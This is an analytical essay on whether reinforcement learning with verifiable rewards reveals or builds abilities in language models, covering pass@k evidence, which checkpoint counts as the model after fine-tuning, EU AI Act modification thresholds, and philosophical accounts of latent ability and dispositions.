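If training teaches a model to solve some new problems but makes it fail others it used to solve, a fall in overall pass@256 can hide the gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training makes this likely. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is almost 100 per cent. More training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it can still make the model worse at other problems. In their experiments with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

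Yuan and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Chance explains part of these changes, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

A second experiment by Yuan and colleagues is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Their algorithm, unlike standard GRPO, penalises the attempts when all eight are wrong. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. The right answers presumably became more likely because the model already gave them a small probability. This counts as an expansion on the measure Yue and colleagues used, but the training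 seems to have revealed an ability rather than built one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems at the edge of what a model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new training made the models able to solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The totals imply that only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved.

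The counts need some caution. Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved problems for one model, but its pass@256 scores imply 53. Another model, which had already learned from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, initially solved only five of the thirty AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. A score that low suggests that something other than ability held it back, perhaps a limit on answer length.

The result is also hard to use as evidence about reinforcement learning because it involved a teacher, and Yue and colleagues already agreed that a teacher's solutions can expand what a model solves. Yet sixty solutions is very little material, so the same gain might count as revealing an ability under an argument based on the size of the change, like those in the last section.

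#### Why hard problems help and easy ones hurt

The choice of training problems explains some of the disagreement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that a model relies on what it learned first, so training on a mix of problems mostly improves its performance on those it already handles well. They call this *primacy bias*. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a network could solve if they had first trained it mostly on a few digits, but not if it started from random weights.

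They then trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on hard problems, easy problems or the full mixture:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench, pass@128 | Minerva, pass@128 | MATH-500, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but its gains were small. Four times as much training lowered pass@128 overall because the model forgot easier problems, though pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved.

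#### New combinations of old steps

A complete solution can also be extremely rare even though the model can do every part of it. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It gets all five right once in 100,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only about 0.3 per cent. If training raises each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the problem on about one attempt in three. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model now regularly produces a complete solution, which the base model almost never did. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise argues that a task isn't necessarily out of reach when the model has never completed it, because the model may already be able to do the parts.

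Experiments have produced such gains. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate simple physical scenes. On test scenes that combined features seen only separately in training, such as a rotating box and a moving box, the share of fully correct programs rose from nearly zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. The share stayed near zero on scenes with a qualitatively new kind of motion.

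*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base model could write expressions of the form A/B + C, but it very rarely did so on puzzles that needed them, even with hundreds of times as many attempts as in training. After reinforcement learning on puzzles that never required this form, the model used it correctly. The model could already write the expression, so training taught it when to use it. That counts as a new ability if the ability in question is solving the puzzle, but not if it is writing the expression.

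### Changes inside the model

The model's internal activity might settle the dispute if pass@k does not. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for *features*, recurring patterns of activity, whose association with reasoning grew during training on one level of difficulty but not on the others. Training on hard problems produced 35 such features, while medium problems produced 4 and easy ones 5.

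Training on the hard problems often made the model worse, which weakens the apparent case for building. It scored 65.0 per cent on MATH-500 after training on them and 72.2 per cent after training on all the data. On one geometry problem, the training rewarded a correct number with no working. Some of the features that grew concerned punctuation-like details of mathematical notation. The experimenters also identified the features from a fully trained model, so a feature that grew during training may have been weakly present from the start. New internal features are therefore poor evidence of a new ability unless performance improves with them.

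Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually changes a model's internal workings very little. They approximated each trained model by assuming that its outputs change linearly as its weights move away from those of the base model. The mismatch between the approximation and the trained model was between 0.04 and 0.13 for models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on written solutions. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what the base model already has, although a small internal change can still matter a great deal.

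*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument for sharpening. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's internal state. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, so the model's internal representation of mistakes did not improve. A similar classifier could easily tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed which answers the model gave but not its reasoning.

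Their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, however, so they would have missed any earlier change. A classifier for arithmetic mistakes would also fail to detect a new way of setting up a problem. And pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, which Yue and colleagues would have counted as evidence against sharpening, though on a test of 128 problems that is a rise of only three problems.

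### How the counting decides the verdict

Whether a model outperforms its base model can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. On the 1,060 new problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B was clearly ahead of its base model up to ten attempts and clearly behind from 61 attempts onward.

The choice of problems can do the same. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their model longer on hard problems, it got worse on the whole test but better on the problems the base model had never solved. Testing only those problems can't show losses, because the base model solved none of them.

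*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training made 5.4 per cent of the problems newly solvable and 6.3 per cent newly unsolvable. Whether this counts as expansion or shrinkage depends on whether the losses are subtracted from the gains. Gains and losses should be kept separate when judging whether training revealed or built an ability, because forgetting one solution is no evidence about how the model acquired another.

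Some findings do not depend on these choices. Reinforcement learning usually raises success on the first attempt, and base models can solve far more problems than their first attempts suggest. The base model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments solved 24.4 per cent of the Minerva problems on an average attempt and 80.9 per cent within 256 attempts. Training therefore often has rare successes to reinforce, and making them common is a clear case of revealing an ability. Fine-tuning on written solutions also kept models ahead at every k in the two studies that tested it, Yue's and Yang's.

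None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning creating a solution that the base model had no chance of producing, because no finite number of failures can establish that the chance was zero. The experiments do show that training made some solutions common that the base model almost never produced. We cannot use pass@k to decide how rare a solution must have been for this to count as building an ability.

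## Which system has the ability after a lasting change

A child who learns to solve rows of shapes is still the same child. After a language model is fine-tuned, the old checkpoint is still on disk and still fails, so it is unclear which system is the *bearer* of the new ability, meaning the one that has it. Researchers who compare a base model with its trained version often talk as if a single model had learned something. But if the tuned copy is a second model, its success is at best indirect evidence about what the first one could do.

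### One changed model or two models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that changing a language model's weights produces a second model. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, or equivalently by the function it computes from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. The same file on two computers is therefore one model. They think this is the only principled way to treat fine-tuning, because tuning an existing model does not differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. A developer can run ten more training steps or ten million, and there is no step at which tuning turns into training.

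Copying is another argument for this view. Suppose an experimenter tunes one copy of a checkpoint on chemistry and another on law. If both tuned models were the original, they would be the same model, but they give different answers. She could call only one of them the original, but she would have no reason to favour either. This problem doesn't arise for a girl who takes up chemistry, because people aren't copied outside philosophers' thought experiments.

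Two models with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the weight file but not any output, so no performance test could distinguish the two versions. For questions about ability, it therefore seems better to identify a model by its function than by its weights.

Harding and Sharadin concede that fine-tuning can be indirect evidence about the original model. If a model learns to do something with very little compute compared with its original training, this suggests that it already had the ability. They also propose limited fine-tuning as a practical substitute for searching through many prompts and settings.

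They think a model with an ability must succeed reliably under some conditions, so an experimenter can check such indirect evidence by looking for conditions under which the model succeeds with its original weights. The model to which Jang and colleagues taught invented capitals passes this check, because it failed with one wording but already gave the right capitals with another. The model that needs a 128-bit cipher key fails the check, because it can read the messages only if the prompt contains the key.

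### Where the model ends

People who agree on the weights can still disagree about what else counts as part of the model. To answer a question in text, the model needs a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a sampling method. Companies often add hidden instructions and content filters. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as background conditions of a test, but they call this choice "largely conventional".

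Their rule for drawing the boundary is the *fixed point perspective*. The more consistently evaluators hold a feature fixed across their tests of a model, the more sense it makes to count that feature as part of the model. Evaluators often vary the prompt and the sampling method, so these count as outside the model. The rule works well for ordinary prompts and fine-tuning, but some kinds of help fall between these two cases.

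#### Detachable adapters

An adapter's extra weights leave the original ones unchanged. Say a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. One common kind of adapter has two thin matrices, A with 8 rows and B with 8 columns, and the layer now computes

Wx + B(Ax)

W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536. A user can remove the adapter at any time to get the original model back, or add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary tuned checkpoint. Since (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax), this checkpoint gives the same outputs as the model with the separate adapter, apart from rounding.

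The checkpoint with the adapter and the merged checkpoint therefore compute the same function, which differs from the original checkpoint's. By Harding and Sharadin's main criterion, adding the adapter creates a second model, even though the adapter can be removed. By their fixed-point rule, the answer depends on the evaluators. A laboratory that runs its tests with and without the adapter should treat it as a background condition, while one that never removes it should treat it as part of the model. These answers don't contradict each other if the model's boundary is a convention, but they mean that a test report has to name both the adapter and the checkpoint.

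#### Soft prompts

A model first converts each token to a vector. A *soft prompt* is a series of extra vectors placed before those of the user's text. Training adjusts these extra vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any word. The model's weights stay frozen.

Twenty such vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, take up 163,840 bytes, about 6,300 times the 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues added by fine-tuning. Help in the context can therefore contain far more trained information than a change to the weights.

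Whether a soft prompt is part of the input is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin's function takes only tokens, so strictly speaking, a soft prompt can't be an input to it. An engineer could get around this by adding twenty new tokens to the vocabulary and using the trained vectors as their entries in the model's table of token vectors. Because that table is part of the weights, this would move the trained vectors from the input to the model without changing the outputs.

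#### Weights that change back

A program can also fine-tune a model for one problem, for instance on a few similar problems with known solutions. The tuned copy answers, and the program then reloads the old checkpoint. The tuning changes the weights but leaves no lasting gain, so if the program skips it next time, the model fails as it did before.

On Harding and Sharadin's view, a second model existed for a few minutes, solved one problem and disappeared. This view is consistent, but crediting every solved problem to a different short-lived model would be awkward. Crediting the ability to the checkpoint together with the tuning program and its stock of solved problems is more useful, because these stay the same from one problem to the next. The fixed-point rule leads to the same answer, as long as the program tunes the model in every test.

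### An agent that keeps notes

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. Some agents save notes to a file and read them in the next session. Such an agent may improve from week to week while its weights stay frozen.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that a memory like ChatGPT's, which lets users specify what it should remember about them, changes only the input to the model. They accept that it may count as a change to the larger AI system. They treat prompts, tools and sampling methods the same way, but they count fine-tuning even some of the weights as a change to the model itself. Harding and Sharadin, however, would treat the extra structure in complicated systems that chain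 many model calls together as a new architecture, and so as a new model.

Deployed systems also usually rely on this kind of memory to keep information between sessions. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write that today's AI systems "remain static after deployment", apart from what they pick up from prompts and retrieved documents. A chatbot that seems to have learned a user's preferences has probably just read them again.

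An experimenter can retest an agent with notes, much like a child, to see whether a gain persists, but can also delete the notes or give them to a different model. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), models wrote down lessons from their own attempts at problems. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights did better at mathematics with its lessons in the context, but smaller models did worse when they read lessons from a larger one. So the system that has the ability is the notes together with a model that can use them.

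### Moving a gain into the weights

Developers can make such a gain permanent through *context distillation*. The teacher is a model with helpful text c in its context, and the student is a copy without that text. For a problem x, training brings the student's p(answer | x) closer to the teacher's p(answer | c, x).

In Ye and colleagues' version, the student first writes an answer without the notes. The teacher then reads this answer with the notes in its context and gives its own probabilities for every token. At each position, training reduces the sum

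Σ p(student) × log₂(p(student) / p(teacher))

over the possible next tokens. Suppose that in a game, the student gives "left" a probability of 80 per cent and "right" 20 per cent, while the teacher, having read the notes, gives the reverse. The sum is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. It falls to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Nobody has to supply the correct move.

Ye and colleagues tried this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model solved 9.4 per cent of 128 test games by itself and 48.4 per cent with notes from earlier games. They had chosen these notes from 300 sets by testing the sets on other games. After training, the model solved 53.9 per cent without any notes. Its score on an unrelated test of following instructions barely changed, from 82.8 to 82.4 per cent.

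The trained model beat the model with notes by only seven games, which could be luck. But the trained models also scored higher in mathematics (80.9 against 79.0 per cent) and in a second game (38.3 against 31.4). Besides learning the content of the notes, they may have benefited from practising on thousands of training problems.

#### From hints to self-distillation

STaR, a method from 2022, trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. If the model failed a problem, the program gave it the correct answer as a hint and prompted it for reasoning that led there. The program then removed the hint, so the model trained on the problem and the reasoning as if it had solved the problem unaided. The weakness is that the program checks only the answer, and a model given the answer can work backwards to it with a bad argument.

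Shenfeld and colleagues use the same model as teacher and student, and help the teacher by giving it full demonstrations. Two other groups independently proposed this algorithm, *self-distillation*, at about the same time. In one task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had to find the right call to a software tool. Without a demonstration, it succeeded on 42 per cent of requests. When it saw a demonstration for the same request, it succeeded on 100 per cent. The demonstration contained the answer, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the model's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid.

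Their experiment with new facts is a clearer case of building. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They asked direct questions, such as which regions an earthquake affected, and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Help | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
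| None | 0% | 0% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The article in the context temporarily built an ability to answer these questions, and self-distillation made nearly all of that ability permanent. The trained models sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, which they had learned from the teacher.

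The training method mattered a great deal, as it did for the capitals in Jang and colleagues' work. In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo model on medical questions with short answers and no reasoning. The model's accuracy was 31.2 per cent before training, 23.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 43.7 per cent after self-distillation on the same data.

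### Vygotsky's "tomorrow" for a line of models

Vygotsky predicted that children will do alone "tomorrow" what they can do today only with help. A frozen model will never make that progress itself, but a successor trained from it may. The Qwen model needed notes to solve about half of the Sokoban games, and the model trained from it solved slightly more than half without them. A series of models can develop much as Vygotsky described if each one starts from the weights of the one before.

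Vygotsky thought help showed which of the child's functions were already maturing, but the Sokoban model's successor solves the games alone because Ye and colleagues trained it to match the helped model. If they had deleted the notes instead, no later model would have improved.

Even so, a model's response to help seems to predict what its successor will gain. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on science questions. Self-distillation did worse with a 3-billion-weight model, which they attribute to the model's weak ability to learn from demonstrations in its context. It did better by four points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven with a 14-billion-weight one.

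The smaller models in Ye and colleagues' experiments are an exception. They did worse when they read a larger model's lessons, but improved when they were trained to match the larger model with the same lessons in its context. After this training, they could do what reading the lessons had not let them do. The training may have transferred some of the larger model's own skill along with the lessons, so what a model can do with one kind of help doesn't limit what its successors can learn.

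### Abilities that can't be combined

Unlike a child's development, a line of models can branch, and an ability that appears on one branch may be incompatible with an ability on another. Imagine a tiny model with a single adjustable weight, w, which starts at 0. Its scores out of 100 on rows of shapes and on a card game are

shapes = 90 − 15(w − 1)²

cards = 90 − 15(w + 1)²

One experimenter tunes a copy for shapes and another tunes a copy for cards:

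| | w | Shapes | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Tuned for shapes | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Tuned for cards | −1 | 30 | 90 |
| Both changes added to the original | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Each experimenter can truthfully report that a small change takes the checkpoint to 90 on the chosen skill. But no value of w takes both scores above 75, because they add up to 150 − 30w², which is never more than 150. Adding both changes to the original doesn't help, because they cancel out.

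A model may be able to reach either of two abilities but not both together. Someone who tunes each of ten copies of a checkpoint for a different skill has tested ten systems. Listing all ten skills as abilities of "the model" could badly overstate what any single copy can do.

Real models have billions of weights, so they have much more room for several skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped when training on the next began, but with self-distillation it kept all three. Losing an old skill while learning a new one can therefore result from the training method, so it doesn't prove that the same weights can't support both.

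A user can also keep both versions of the tiny model and add a program that chooses which one gets each problem. If the program chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time, the expected score on either skill is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87. The whole system is then good at both skills, although neither model is on its own. If the versions are made with detachable adapters, the system needs only one full set of weights.

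### How European law counts models

Lawmakers also need an answer, because the European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting how the models were made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

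If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10²³ computing operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk. A new provider's duties cover only the modification, though they are heavier for models with systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

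One third of the original training compute is a very large amount of fine-tuning. If the original training covered 15 trillion tokens, a company that fine-tuned all the weights with the same compute per token would need more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. The 90,000 attempts in Morris and colleagues' experiment would come to only 90 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. The Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold at first and left room to change its approach.

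The result also depends on who does the tuning. The Commission counts everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life. A developer could therefore train its model far past the threshold and still have the same model, while a customer who ran the same training would become the provider of a new one. This distinction makes sense for deciding who has to write the documentation, but the two sets of weights would have the same abilities.

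Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how much an altered model's behaviour has changed, which is a criterion closer to ability. They see no objective point at which the altered model becomes a distinct one. One of their measures adds up the absolute changes in a model's scores across several capabilities. For the tiny model, tuning for shapes changes the scores by 15 + 45 = 60 points, and tuning for cards also changes them by 60. The two tuned models differ by 60 + 60 = 120 points.

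Under a 100-point limit on behavioural change, each tuned model would count as the same model as the original, but the two tuned models would count as different models. Two things identical to a third must be identical to each other, so such a limit cannot define identity. It may still be a good way to decide when a model needs new tests.

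## Whether "latent ability" has a stable meaning

People who agree on which checkpoint they are discussing and what counts as part of the model can still disagree about whether it has a latent ability, because researchers use the phrase for at least four different properties. In the definitions below, w stands for the weights, x for a problem of the relevant kind, and s for the success rate that counts as reliable.

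- *Stored information.* A decoder that someone has fitted on other problems can pick out the right answer to x from the model's internal activity.
- *A disposition to succeed.* For some trigger T, such as a prompt, p(correct | T, x, w) ≥ s.
- *Nearness to the skill.* Some training that adds at most b bits to w produces weights w′ with p(correct | x, w′) ≥ s.
- *Probability of success.* p(correct | x, w) ≥ ε, where ε is much smaller than s.

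The last two are the easiest to refute. The checkpoint without the cipher key needs only 16 bytes of training to read the messages, but it can't read them now. A program that outputs random whole numbers from 0 to 999 gets an AIME problem right one time in a thousand, so it would qualify under the probability criterion if ε is 0.0005. Stored information and dispositions fail too, but their flaws are harder to find.

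### Two kinds of potential

The distinction between revealing and building an ability is much older than mental testing. In *On the Soul* (reproduced in English on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), Aristotle describes two senses in which someone can be a potential knower. Any human being is one in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar but isn't using it is one in the second sense, because she can use it at will if nothing outside prevents her. The first person needs instruction, while the second only has to start using what she has, and Aristotle thinks that whatever brings this about should not be called teaching. He draws the same distinction between a boy and a grown man who are both potential generals.

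A latent ability should presumably be Aristotle's second kind of potential, a skill already learned but not in use. Being near a skill is then not enough, since a checkpoint can be near a skill and still need instruction. Aristotle distinguishes the two kinds partly by whether the learner changes, and he finds it absurd to say that a builder is altered by using his skill to build a house. But a prompt can instruct a model without altering its frozen weights, for example by giving it the rules of a card game it has never seen.

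Modern philosophers distinguish *general* from *specific* abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racket and ball. A model whose server cuts off every answer after ten tokens may likewise have the general ability to write a proof.

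Abilities also differ in how wide a range of circumstances they cover. A player who can serve only on a windless day with no distractions has a *local* ability, and so does a model that names the right capital only when the question is worded one way. People use "latent" for both this case and the cut-off proof, although the model needs a better prompt to name the capital and a longer limit to finish the proof.

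### Masks and finks

On a simple theory, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Philosophers have two kinds of counterexample. In one, called *masking*, a glass packed in styrofoam won't break when struck, although it is as fragile as before.

The other kind comes from C. B. Martin, who in 1994 imagined a dead wire attached to a machine he called an electro-fink. As *Minkish dispositions* retells it, the machine reliably detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. Current would therefore flow if anyone tested the wire, even though the wire is dead until then. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. A *fink* is something that creates or removes a disposition when someone tests for it.

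Some kinds of help for models unmask an ability, while others work like finks:

| Help | Effect on the ability |
|---|---|
| Lifting a limit on answer length | Unmasks it |
| The password for a locked skill | Unmasks it |
| Steering with numbers calculated from birth years, after which a model states capitals | Unmasks it |
| The rules of an invented card game, in the prompt | Supplies a missing part for as long as the rules are there |
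| Fine-tuning on the cipher key | Creates it, like the electro-fink |
| Fine-tuning that makes a model forget | Removes it, like the machine in reverse |

Some cases are hard to classify. Shenfeld and colleagues' model got worse at medical questions after ordinary fine-tuning on short answers without reasoning. The training may have destroyed some of the model's skill, or it may only have masked the skill by teaching the model to skip the reasoning. An experimenter could check by prompting the tuned model to reason. Password-locked models are also hard to classify, because the lock is in the model's weights, whereas packing is separate from the glass it protects. One could say that such a model is disposed to succeed only when it gets the password.

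#### A repaired theory of dispositions

The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, tried to repair the simple theory. He starts from the *causal basis* of a disposition, the property of the glass that joins with the blow to cause the breaking. On his analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response r to a stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B that meets two conditions:

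1. If s happened and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r.
2. B would be the whole of the thing's own contribution to causing r.

The first condition covers a glass that would lose its fragility when struck. It still counts as fragile because it would break if it kept B. A model with frozen weights keeps B throughout the test, so a prompt can't act as a fink on a disposition whose basis is in the weights. A prompt can still mask the disposition, as when badly chosen examples make a model fail questions it had solved without them. Fine-tuning changes the weights during the test, so it can act as a fink.

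The second condition settles the cipher case. Lewis considers a glass that has one of the two properties needed for breaking and would gain the other when struck. It would break, but he thinks it isn't fragile beforehand. By the same reasoning, the checkpoint that lacked the key did not have the ability before training, no matter how short the key is.

In another of his examples, a glass would lose one causal basis for fragility when struck and immediately gain a different one. The glass is fragile and would break, but not because of the fragility it had before it was struck. Fine-tuning could do the same to a model. Suppose a checkpoint can solve rows of shapes by checking one feature at a time, and training on thousands of rows replaces this method with a shortcut. The tuned copy can still solve the rows, but its success doesn't come from the ability the original had.

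*Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's analysis has counterexamples too. The analysis also leaves open which stimulus goes with which word. For "poison", the stimulus could be swallowing it or, more precisely, swallowing it without the antidote. Lewis regards this as a question about the word "poison" that a theory of dispositions doesn't have to answer. The same question arises for "latent ability", but ordinary usage is much less help in answering it.

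### Succeeding by trying

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who test models rely on a version of the disposition view. On this "orthodox" analysis, a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds across problems of the relevant kind. The analysis explains how a model can fail with one prompt and succeed with another without gaining or losing an ability.

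The reliability condition is meant to exclude luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. It could produce any answer, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would write a particular 100-token solution only about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. It would be silly to say that UNIFORM has a latent ability to do mathematics, so a nonzero probability of answering correctly can't be enough.

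But reliability doesn't exclude every kind of coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. If a program worked out each sum and put the result in the prompt as the number to output, any model that can copy would be right every time. Taken literally, the orthodox analysis implies that this model can add, and that it can do any other task for which the person writing the prompts knows the answers.

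Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds *when it tries*. They do not mean that the model has intentions, and they take no position on whether models are agents. A model counts as trying to add if its being directed at adding is the best explanation of its output. They propose a behavioural test with two parts:

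- The output changes when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24.
- The output stays the same when she changes something that doesn't matter, such as "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34".

The model told to output 57 fails the first part because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to say 57, but it fails the second part because rewording the instruction would probably change the number.

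To test whether a model has an ability, Harding and Sharadin would give it many problems under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts, and check whether the rest are reliably correct. If a model refuses 160 of 200 requests and succeeds on 38 of the 40 it attempts, its success rate is 19 per cent over all requests but 95 per cent over its attempts. They warn against relying on a figure like the second if the model attempts only a narrow range of problems, and the 40 could well be the easy ones.

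This gives a useful account of some kinds of help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt work partly by getting the model to try the right task, while a prompt to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Safety training mostly works by making the model less likely to try.

#### Rules that pass the test

The test excludes prompts that contain the answer but allows prompts that supply other information the model lacks, such as the rules of the invented card game. With those rules in its context, a model changes its move when its cards change but not when only the wording changes. This counts as trying to play, and the model may succeed reliably. If any prompt can be a background condition, the model had the ability to play this game before anyone wrote the rules.

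An experimenter can separate these cases by changing the content of the help as well as the problem:

| The answer changes with | Example | What the help probably did |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | A reminder to take care | Revealed an ability |
| The problem and the content of the help | The rules of the card game | Temporarily built an ability |
| The content of the help only | "Output 57" | Gave away the answer |

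The middle row is the least certain. A model that follows instructions closely may apply a false rule even though it could apply the true one unaided, so a change in its answers doesn't prove that it needed the help.

#### Being unable to try

Defining ability by what would happen if someone tried faces an old objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Keith Lehrer's example of a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one from the bowl if he chose to but can't bring himself to choose it. It seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, have some of the same problems.

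Harding and Sharadin consider this objection using the case of safety training that works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to try to write hate speech. They think we would want to say that the model has lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. One possible amendment requires that the model have a practically available action that leads to success. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that carry out the action. This again requires a threshold like ε. If the threshold is low enough, nearly any model would count as able to try, but if it is high, a password-locked model might count as losing its skill whenever the password is missing.

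### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't state

Stored information may look like the most solid of the four candidates, since the weights are just numbers in a file. But whether a file contains a fact depends on how one is allowed to read it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make this part of their definition of knowledge. They take a question with a set of correct and incorrect answers, and a method that uses the model to score each answer. The model's knowledge is then

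K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer or the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The other method was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state.

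One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. The two correct answers and four incorrect ones formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of the answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

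On average, the probe found 40 per cent more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones. These failures put the success rate below about 0.4 per cent, so an experimenter who relied on repeated attempts would probably conclude that the model didn't know these facts.

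Gekhman and colleagues describe such facts as perfectly known, which is true by their definition, but the probe can score an answer only after someone has shown it to the model. It therefore measures something closer to recognition than recall, as when a person can't think of a name but can pick it out of a list. Even the recognition can be weak. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 per cent chance of being correct and ranked it first because the other answers scored much lower. Some correct answers will also rank first by luck. If there are m wrong answers, a random ranking puts the correct one first for one question in m + 1, so ranking first is weak evidence of knowledge when m is small.

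Their attempt to use the hidden knowledge shows the same limit. Generating an answer by picking the most likely token at each step gave 21.2 per cent accuracy, and using the probe to choose from the 1,000 answers gave 23.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent when the experimenters added the correct answer to the pool wherever the model had missed it, so most of the possible gain depended on them supplying the answer.

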